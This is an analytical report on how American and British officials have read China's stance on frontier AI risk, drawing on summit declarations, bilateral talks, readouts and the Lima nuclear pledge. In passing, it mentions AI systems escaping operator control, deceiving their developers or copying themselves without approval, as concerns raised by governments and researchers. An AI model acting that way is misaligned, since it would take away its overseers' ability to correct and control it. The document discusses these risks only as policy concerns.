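# How US and UK officials have read China's AI safety stance in summits and bilateral talks

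## What did China sign, and what did the texts say?

Since late 2023 China has joined a run of international meetings about the risks of artificial intelligence. It has endorsed two declarations, held government talks with the United States, and agreed with Washington that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. American and British officials have had to judge from these acts whether Beijing shares their concern that the most capable AI systems could do severe harm. The main events are these:

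- November 2023, Bletchley Park, England: China, the United States, Britain and others endorse a declaration on AI safety.
- May 2024, Geneva: American and Chinese officials hold government talks on AI.
- November 2024, Lima: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025, Paris: China endorses a second declaration, which the United States and Britain refuse to sign.
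- May 2026, Beijing: President Donald Trump and Xi hold the first of their three meetings that year.
- September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.
- November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet again, and Xi calls for AI to stay under human control.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risk is severe harm from such models, caused either by deliberate misuse or by loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. The Lima principle, human control of nuclear use, is much narrower. It requires that a person, not an AI system, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a government could hold to it firmly while having no view about frontier models.

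A declaration is a joint political text that governments endorse but that does not legally bind them. People usually say that governments "signed" a declaration, though the word is imprecise. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending "agreed to" the Bletchley text, which ends with a list of the countries "represented".

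Bilateral meetings usually produce readouts instead. Each government publishes its own summary of the meeting, and the two often differ. After the September 2026 summit, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and would set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese state news agency's account of the same outcomes, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), calls it an "AI dialogue" and doesn't mention the new name. The two versions match on substance: talks on risks and benefits, a next round in November, and an incident channel, which is a direct line for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general,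 but researchers normally use it to mean AI that exceeds all human ability. Someone who saw only the American version could easily conclude, wrongly, that China had agreed to talks specifically about that kind of AI.

### The Bletchley and Paris texts

Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the resulting statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Much of it concerns familiar problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, but one paragraph addresses "frontier" AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day (plus some narrow systems with dangerous abilities). The signatories explicitly named both kinds of frontier risk: "potential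 intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* came out of the Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, which France and India co-chaired. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed it, according to Business Standard (2025). Their priorities were access to AI for poorer countries, open and trustworthy systems, competitive markets, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. The signatories also praised the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on AI safety, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They did not mention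 frontier models, catastrophic harm or loss of control.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Yes, with a definition | No |
| Catastrophic harm | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes, as "issues of control" | No |
| Other risks and problems | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, disinformation, bias, privacy | Digital divides, market concentration, information integrity, energy use |
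| What governments undertake | Joint research on frontier risk, national risk-based policies, further summits | Wider access to AI, study of its effects on work and energy, cooperation on governance |
| Binding in law | No | No |
| China | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| United States and Britain | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

Neither text asks much of a government. At Bletchley the countries "resolve" to cooperate so as to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Their agenda has two items: build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and build "respective risk-based policies" at home, while recognising that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" turn up five times between them. The language about companies is somewhat firmer. Developers of frontier AI have a "particularly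 strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations, although on transparency the governments only "encourage" them. The declaration sets no level of capability at which anyone must stop, creates no inspector, and attaches no penalty to doing nothing. A government could agree with every sentence and change none of its policies. (This is as true of Britain and the United States as it is of China.)

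The Paris statement is no stronger. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) lists the EU member states' approval of it under "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument).

China endorsed the Bletchley text, which names catastrophic harm, and fifteen months later endorsed a text that does not. The frontier paragraph was evidently not a condition for its signature, which makes it harder to read a lot into the first endorsement. Both documents also contain things China had been asking for, notably help for developing countries and, at Bletchley, room for national differences, so an official cannot tell from the signature alone which paragraphs Beijing cared about. Two cases are not many, and the Bletchley endorsement still means something, because China could have stayed away or held out for milder wording than "catastrophic".

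### Beijing's own phrases

Chinese officials describe their position with three stock phrases, all of which appear in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a statement of principles that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit. "People-centred" means that AI should increase human wellbeing while respecting people's rights and "social security" (here, the security of society), which hardly touches frontier risk. "AI for good" can cover the misuse half of frontier risk, because the same passage calls for a joint fight against misuse of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised criminals. Only "under human control" can cover loss of control, but in the 2023 text it is an instruction to research and development bodies, listed with explainability, accurate data and systems that people can review and trace, all of which also apply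 to ordinary software. Xi himself has since used the phrase, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and with Trump in November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He did not explain what losing that control would look like.

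Translation and shared wording also make the phrases hard to interpret from outside. Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so AI "safety" in an English translation may refer to accidents, hackers, or the stability of the state. The Bletchley text itself calls for AI that is "human-centric" and that people use "for good and for all", so a Chinese official who repeats such words may be endorsing the Western concern, restating the Chinese initiative, or both.

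China pairs these phrases with complaints about foreign restrictions on AI. In the 2023 initiative, it opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, which is how Beijing usually describes American controls on exports of advanced technology. In the Shanghai speech, Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, then immediately asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. An American official who sees common ground in the call for human control will probably still take the objection that follows as a request to lift export controls.

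### What an official could conclude from a signature

An official might conclude from all this that China wants a say in the talks, that it accepts that the risk exists, or that it will accept burdensome limits to reduce that risk. Each conclusion is stronger than the one before, and they need quite different evidence.

China's attendance and signature are almost enough to show that it wants influence over the rules for AI. Its endorsement of both declarations fits that reading, as does its effort to set up its own institution. In Shanghai, Xi announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, now existed in that city, and he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. A government that wanted influence over the rules would do these things whether or not it worried about frontier models.

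China's signature on a text someone else drafted is weak evidence that it accepts that the risk exists. Better evidence would be Chinese officials repeatedly describing the specific harm in their own words, without a foreign text to prompt them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" alongside "unprecedented opportunities", but the phrase is too vague to count, since it could refer to almost anything. Xi came closer to describing a specific harm in his Shanghai speech, where he spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" and asked for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Those measures suit accidents and attacks more than problems like biased hiring software.

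The most concrete statement comes from a lower-level official, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs. He told a meeting in Xi'an in August 2026 that some models "are said to have the capability to attack critical infrastructure". In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) put this under the heading of keeping AI secure and controllable, and added that countries must face such risks squarely. This is recognisably a frontier risk, but it concerns misuse rather than loss of control. The phrase "are said to" also leaves open whether the Chinese government believes the reports, and Sun did not say whose models he meant. To support the conclusion for loss of control, an official would want to see Chinese counterparts discuss how a system might escape its operators, ideally in closed talks with no audience to please, or see Chinese authorities testing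 models for it at home.

To show that it will accept limits that go against its own interests, China would have to give something up, by holding back or delaying a capable model, letting outsiders test one, or handing over information it would rather keep. Even specific statements are not enough, because China sacrifices little by making them. Calls for open-source AI or an end to export controls would not count either, since China would gain from both. Outsiders would also need some way to check what China had done, or foreign officials would learn nothing from it.

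On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a statement about testing AI models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. The list does not show whether Beijing declined or London never asked, so China's absence cannot count as a refusal. China's endorsement on the first day shows that it accepted a risk, but not whether it would accept limits such as taking part in testing.

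Even a real sacrifice would leave some doubt about China's motive. China might accept a limit because it fears loss of control, because the limit would also slow an American lead, or because it would get chips in return. Chinese leaders might also fully believe in the risk and still refuse any limit because they expect the United States to break its side of the agreement. Officials therefore need evidence beyond China's acceptance or refusal of limits to judge whether its leaders believe in the risk.

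The incident channel could eventually provide some evidence that China's safety stance is more than diplomacy. If Beijing used it to report that a Chinese company had lost control of a model, it would be admitting an embarrassing failure to its main rival. The agreement to open the channel is much weaker evidence. Berkowitz noted in September 2026 that it was unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

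## What did British and American officials make of China's signatures at Bletchley and Paris?

British ministers had to form a view of Beijing before it signed anything, because they had to decide whether to invite China to Bletchley. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September 2023, during a row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. In remarks quoted by HuffPost UK, he said Britain could not keep its public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations". That argument rests on what China can build, and would hold even if Chinese leaders had never considered frontier risk.

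Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made much the same case a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers, which is a modest standard. He wanted the summit to produce a first international statement on the nature of the risks, since countries did not yet have a shared understanding of them. The risks he listed were chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and loss of control, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over loss of control and that some experts thought it would never happen. Britain's own position on it was therefore fairly tentative, and it would be odd to demand more conviction from Beijing.

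Several senior figures in Sunak's own Conservative Party wanted China kept out. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought that talking to China made Britain look weak, and said that the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement", as The Independent reported. The more relevant objection here came from Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, who wrote to him predicting that a Chinese signature would be worthless. *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, an opinion piece by Horsfall in the *South China Morning Post*, quotes her as writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit.

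Sunak answered his critics on the summit's second day, after China had endorsed the declaration. "Both were wrong," he said of those who had argued that Britain shouldn't invite China and those who had said it could never get an agreement. China's signature did refute the second group, but Truss had objected that China would not keep its word, and it was too early to know that one day after the signing.

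Her prediction has been hard to test because the Bletchley text required so little of its signatories. The summit did produce one definite promise. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that every country had committed to nominate experts for an international report on the science of AI, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair. China kept this undemanding promise when Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences joined the report's advisory panel.

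Sunak also drew a larger conclusion from the signatures. He said the world had lacked a shared understanding of the risks until that week, and that the new statement supplied one, covering everything from bias to "losing control of AI completely". In effect, he was saying that China accepted that the risk exists. He went further, saying the summit's achievements showed "the political will and the capability to control this technology". A joint description of a danger is poor evidence that China or any other signatory has the will to act on it, and Sunak was praising a summit he had hosted.

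### What Wu said, and the meetings China missed

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to Bletchley, where he used his speech at the opening session mainly to make requests. According to *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, his delegation called for more representation of developing countries in AI governance and for an international mechanism with "universal participation". It also offered to strengthen exchanges on AI safety and promoted three of Beijing's general foreign policy initiatives. Horsfall adds that Wu wanted AI technologies made available to the public "on open source terms".

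Neither account shows Wu describing a model escaping its operators or helping someone build a weapon. Any ministers who wanted to hear Chinese officials explain the danger in their own words got little of that from this speech. Wu's requests would have suited China whether or not its leaders feared frontier AI, because wider access to foreign models helps its companies and universal participation gives its diplomats a vote.

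The American delegation said little about China in public. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, shared the platform with Wu and told the session that countries that compete hard should still look for global solutions to global problems. This was a reason for talking to Beijing, much like Cleverly's, and did not commit her to any view of what Beijing believed.

British ministers limited what China could attend. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said China's presence was important because it was a "major AI power", but he told Bloomberg Television that "like-minded countries" would work together in some sessions, so it "might not be appropriate for China to join". Global Times, which quoted him, complained that London had earlier considered shutting Chinese delegates out of half the sessions for fear of spying. Horsfall writes that Chinese officials attended on both days, but the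 hosts did not invite them to a meeting on AI's safety and security risks.

When Sunak announced the agreement to test new models before release, he credited it to "like-minded governments and AI companies". Dowden had also used the word "like-minded". The agreement does not name China, and the repeated wording makes it likely that Britain never offered China a place.

So ministers trusted China enough to describe the risk jointly with it, but not enough to discuss how governments would test for it. The exclusion doesn't necessarily mean they doubted China's sincerity. Testing frontier models means handling details of how they work and where they fail, and a government worried about espionage would keep those details from a rival even if it were sure the rival feared loss of control. Still, London could have learned far more about Beijing's intentions from whether China took part in testing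 or refused than from its signature, and the British arrangements ruled out that evidence from the start.

### Seoul

The next summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted in May 2024, produced two government texts, and China is not on the official list of signatories for either. Ten countries and the European Union, the same group that had agreed on testing at Bletchley, signed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the second text, which came from a wider meeting of ministers that China attended.

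The ministers' statement was more specific than the Bletchley text about how a model might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without approval. Its signatories also agreed to work towards thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. If China considered this text and declined it, it endorsed a general warning in 2023 but backed away when other governments started to spell out the danger and what to do about it. That would be more informative than either of its signatures. But Beijing gave no public reason, and it could equally have objected to a process that began with a leaders' meeting it did not attend.

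No British or American minister seems to have drawn a public conclusion from the gap. The British government instead publicized voluntary safety commitments by sixteen AI companies, one of which, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Zhipu's commitment is weak evidence of the Chinese government's views, although the company probably would not have made it against Beijing's wishes.

### Two refusals at Paris

In February 2025 the positions reversed when China signed the Paris statement and Britain and the United States did not. The British and American governments gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing, though their refusals came on the same day and are often grouped together.

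A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Britain did join separate agreements at the summit on cybersecurity and sustainability, which is consistent with the claim that it objected to this text in particular. Three days after the summit closed, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute. The change suggests that the government wanted more emphasis on security, or at least wanted to appear to.

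JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. His speech is the closest thing to an official American explanation for the refusal to sign. It mainly criticized heavy regulation, especially European rules, and censorship.

He then turned to "authoritarian regimes", without naming China. He said some of them had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said the United States would block such efforts and protect its AI and chips from theft. He warned the other governments present that they would never benefit in the long term from partnering with such regimes, and gave cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G telephone equipment as examples. He said buyers were chaining themselves to an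 "authoritarian master" that wanted to get inside their information infrastructure. Few listeners can have doubted that he meant China, since it is the leading exporter of both products.

Vance based his reading of China on Beijing's record on theft, surveillance and exports. In that reading, the danger is what the Chinese state will do with AI that works as intended. A Chinese official could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still fit Vance's description, because a government that wants AI for surveillance has good reason to want it obedient.

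Neither government publicly treated China's Paris signature as evidence of how it viewed frontier risk, and they were right not to. A signature is evidence of concern only if a government that fears the risk is more likely to sign than one that doesn't. That was true to some degree at Bletchley, where an indifferent government might have resisted the word "catastrophic" or worried that rivals would later use it to justify restrictions. The Paris text left frontier risk out and offered several things China wanted anyway, so a China that thought frontier risk was a Western fantasy would have been almost as likely to sign as one that feared it.

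Britain's refusal to sign in Paris also shows that signatures were a poor measure of concern about AI safety. Judged by signatures alone, China would have seemed more concerned in February 2025 than Britain, which had convened the first safety summit and built the first government institute for testing frontier models. Britain declined partly because it found the text too weak on security, so China's signature could hardly have reassured it.

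A year later, the United States, Britain and China were among the more than eighty countries that endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The declaration is voluntary and deals largely with spreading AI's benefits. Although the United States endorsed it, a White House adviser told the same summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. American officials therefore knew from their own endorsement how little one can commit a government to, and there is no sign that they or British officials read more into China's.

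### Britain's own channel to Beijing

Some outside experts thought Britain was missing an opportunity. As David Lammy, the new Labour government's foreign secretary, travelled to China in October 2024, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged him to build on Bletchley. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued that neither country wants terrorists to build a bioweapon with AI or a powerful system to deceive its developers. He thought Chinese leaders had grown more concerned about AI safety since the summit. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent loss of human control, and a Communist Party planning document had tied AI safety to national security.

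How much this adds to the Bletchley signature depends on whether Li and Wang described a system that its developers cannot rein in, or repeated the stock phrase about human control, and Singer paraphrases them instead of quoting. He took three proposals from a statement by Western and Chinese scientists:

- agreements on how national AI safety authorities would prepare for and handle emergencies;
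- a framework for halting the development of models that reach certain levels of risk;
- shared funding for research into ways of checking developers' safety claims.

The second would require China to give something up, so China's answer would be worth having. Singer also warned that technical exchanges could inadvertently improve China's AI, and said British officials should vet each one for that risk.

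Britain and China held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2025, apparently their first. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the chairs as Sun Xiaobo, who headed the ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, a director at the British Foreign Office. Officials also came from China's planning, science, industry and internet agencies, and from Britain's technology and trade departments, Cabinet Office and embassy.

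By the Chinese ministry's account, the two sides exchanged views on AI's "opportunities and challenges" and on their own policies. They supported further cooperation for the "sound, safe, and orderly development" of AI, and agreed to help developing countries and to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital technology. One of the two governments had spent two years trying to interest the world in frontier risk, but the ministry hinted at the subject only with the word "safe" and did not mention frontier models, dangerous misuse, loss of control or testing.

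Britain had published no readout of the meeting when AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, covered it. The newsletter says that frontier safety might well have been on the agenda, given Britain's interest in it, but that Concordia AI could not confirm this. If Jones raised loss of control and Sun engaged with it in private, British officials learned something useful about Beijing that they did not make public. They may also have raised it and got nowhere, or left it out to keep a first meeting friendly. A few days earlier, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, had combined talk of safety with a complaint about restrictions, a familiar Chinese pairing. The newsletter reports that he spoke of the need for risk testing and assessments, while warning that "some in the UK" risked "overstretching the concept of national security".

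The two governments held another dialogue in Beijing exactly a year later, on 20 May 2026. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), a notice from a regulatory news service, lists the same chairs and agencies. The agenda had barely changed. The two sides exchanged views on opportunities, challenges and policy, supported stronger practical cooperation and agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance. MLex was summarising an official statement in Chinese, so this is presumably Beijing's version again, and the summary does not mention frontier risk. The British government evidently thought the channel worth keeping, but outsiders still could not tell whether the two sides had discussed loss of control.

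Outside these dialogues, Britain has treated China as both a source of AI risk and a partner against it, sometimes within weeks of each other. In January 2026 the two countries set up a forum where security officials could discuss cyberattacks in private and keep them from escalating, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026). That autumn Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that China would frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. A Chinese spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that such claims would damage Britain's credibility in "global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Beijing was hinting that its cooperation on safety depended partly on Britain staying silent about hacking.

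A month later Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, made the fullest British appeal to Beijing since Bletchley. She told the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, that China challenged Britain's security but had "a valuable voice" on AI. Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, quotes her as saying the two countries "can agree" on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and evaluation, and the principle that humans "must remain in control". She also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. Sunak's government had kept testing among like-minded countries, so this was a real change in what a senior British official would propose.

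Metreweli recalled the Bletchley declaration in proposing talks with China about AI risks, but announced no agreement or timetable, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). Britain can't do much of this alone. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) suggests that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but concedes that it would need the support of both Washington and Beijing.

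"Can agree" is also a statement about what is possible, and leaves open what Chinese leaders believe. Elsewhere in the speech, Metreweli came closer to addressing their beliefs. She spoke of quiet channels to Britain's adversaries, who are "often just as concerned by the extraordinary changes in our world" (Metreweli, 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, official transcript). An intelligence chief may have good private grounds for this claim. But she did not name China in that passage, and the changes she had been describing included war and collapsing trust as well as AI.

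## What did the Biden administration conclude from Geneva and the nuclear statement?

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden met Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco, and they agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he had believed Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were convinced "at a conceptual level" that the two countries had to cooperate. American officials first tested that impression on 14 May 2024, when the two governments met behind closed doors in Geneva. They came away discouraged because the Chinese delegation showed little interest in frontier risk. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed on a single sentence about nuclear weapons. The Biden administration presented it as progress on AI safety, although it barely addresses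 frontier AI.

### What Washington wanted from Geneva

The White House said the day before the Geneva talks that the two sides would exchange views on how each government understood the risks of advanced AI. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) reports that they would also discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety". So American officials did not think that China's signature at Bletchley had settled what Beijing thought about those risks. One official mentioned the summit to reporters, but only as a sign that the two governments were "already engaged in AI diplomacy" (*US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*, Breaking Defense, 2024).

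The officials ruled out technical collaboration, joint frontier research and any negotiation over "technology protection policies", which include the export controls that keep advanced AI chips from China. Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that one official complained that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The talks would let Washington raise this directly.

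The administration met with China to "reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict", according to an official quoted in NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024). Like Cleverly's case for inviting China to Bletchley, this reason doesn't depend on China having the same fears. If anything, it is stronger when the two sides see the danger differently, because they are then more likely to misread each other.

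Because chips and joint research were not up for negotiation, Geneva was a fairly good test of whether Chinese officials would discuss frontier risk for its own sake. The test was imperfect because a delegation that was worried about AI might still have spent most of the day protesting against export controls if it had orders to do so.

### Delegations and readouts

Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Their team came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent people from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its state planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House readout.

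Neither government listed its defence ministry, which suggests they did not plan detailed work on military AI. The US delegation included the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls that China most wanted changed. China seems to have treated Geneva largely as a matter of relations with Washington. The Chinese chair, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, whereas the ministry's arms control chief chaired the dialogue with Britain a year later.

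Both readouts came out the next day. Yang's department posted the Chinese one on a social media account, and the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) translated it.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| AI risk | The two sides compared approaches to safety and risk management | The two sides compared views on risk, and both saw opportunities and risks |
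| Principles | AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | AI should be "people-centred" and used "for good" |
| International rules | Build global consensus | Give the United Nations the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

When the White House complained about "misuse" of AI, it was accusing the Chinese state, not terrorists or criminals. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that its spokesperson, Adrienne Watson, did not say what kind of misuse she meant. The Biden administration took AI safety much more seriously than Trump's, but nine months before Vance's speech in Paris it was already describing China as a source of AI risk as well as a possible partner against it.

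Neither readout shows the two sides agreeing on any particular danger. But readouts are a poor guide to a seven-hour conversation, and people who attended have since said more about it.

### What the participants thought they had learned

The American delegation arrived with high hopes. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that, according to four people who attended, the Chinese dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. This is the most direct evidence available of how Chinese officials responded to concerns about loss of control, and it counts against the idea that Beijing shared the American concern in 2024. The four are unnamed and spoke two years later, but their account fits the Chinese readout, which protested against restrictions and did not mention loss of control.

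The discussion of nuclear weapons apparently went better. Soon after the meeting, The Japan Times (2024) reported that roughly nine officials from each side had stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. So Chinese officials did respond to an AI danger that involved weapons they already had, but much less to one that depended on future models.

Sullivan thought the Chinese dismissal was sincere. He said Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a human can) was coming soon, so they found talk of losing control of AI "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how China was using AI, mostly in particular industries. He also thought their "level of urgency was considerably lower than ours", and that they saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

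Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, is more suspicious and doubts China's claims that it has no interest in general AI and knows little about its risks. He points out that leaders of Chinese AI labs have complained openly that a shortage of computing power holds them back at the frontier. Their complaints are good evidence that Chinese companies want to build the most capable models, but weaker evidence about the officials in Geneva, because a government can want a technology without having thought much about its risks.

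Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, concludes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees AI talks as a way to get technology and close the gap with the United States. In his account, Washington sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats to complain about chip controls. He links this to a wider distrust of arms control, writing that some Chinese military strategists believe the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to Washington.

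Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives the same account of the mismatch, saying that the two sides "expected to have different conversations". Both Singer and McGuire make the Chinese delegation sound more purely diplomatic than the official lists do. Four of its six bodies dealt with science, industry, economic planning or the internet. Those agencies may have sent staff who handle foreign relations, but the Chinese readout names only Yang, so it can't confirm this.

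These explanations are compatible, since Chinese officials could have found loss of control far-fetched and also come to Geneva to object to export controls on chips. Their dismissal of loss of control is better evidence of what they believed, because they would have complained about export controls in any case.

Sullivan was not entirely comfortable with existential questions about AI either. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he called them "too imponderable at the moment" and said he preferred to work on concrete problems such as cyberattacks. He insisted that he took the extreme risks seriously, which the Chinese in Geneva apparently did not do, but the difference between him and them was partly one of degree.

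The two governments held no second round before Biden left office. Sullivan's account suggests that the talks lapsed more through drift than through a decision to stop. Beijing expected a long process, the American election was less than six months away, and Washington had refused in advance to negotiate on the subject China cared about most. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that Geneva produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. Center still had doubts two years later, when he spoke to NPR, the American public radio network, before the September 2026 summit (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*).

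### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi last met during Biden's presidency on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also affirmed the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety, and called for care in developing military AI. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

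US officials had for some time wanted China to commit to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States made that commitment itself in 2022. In June 2023, Sullivan announced that the White House would seek a global accord barring AI from authorizing a nuclear strike without a human in the decision, as reported in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China to match the US commitment, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. US officials declined to say whether the Geneva talks would prioritize the nuclear question.

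Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, though he admits that it sounds easy, since hardly any reasonable person wants AI to control nuclear weapons. China was suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing China would distance itself from Russia. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had also resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months.

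These obstacles concern nuclear diplomacy and do not depend on what Chinese leaders thought of AI. The long negotiation therefore makes the sentence a more impressive diplomatic achievement, but not better evidence that China feared AI. Geneva was also not the sentence's only source, because American officials had been asking for the pledge well before then, although *China, US launch AI dialogue*, in Concordia AI's newsletter, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the agreement.

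Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made this statement before, and he called it an important step on "AI safety and risk". One reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to endorse a text from a military AI conference in Seoul (not the AI summit held there in May) that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. The reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its mind and, if so, why. "I can't speak to their decision-making," Sullivan said, according to the White House transcript, adding only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside.

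He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. On that view, the agreement mattered mostly because it showed that the two countries could reach one.

### How much the nuclear pledge shows

The pledge shows that China was willing to say publicly that people should control one military decision, the use of nuclear weapons. But a Chinese leader who had never worried about losing control of AI would still have had good reasons to accept it. Any leader wants to decide for himself whether to start a nuclear war, and a party that insists on commanding the army is unlikely to delegate that decision to a general, let alone to software.

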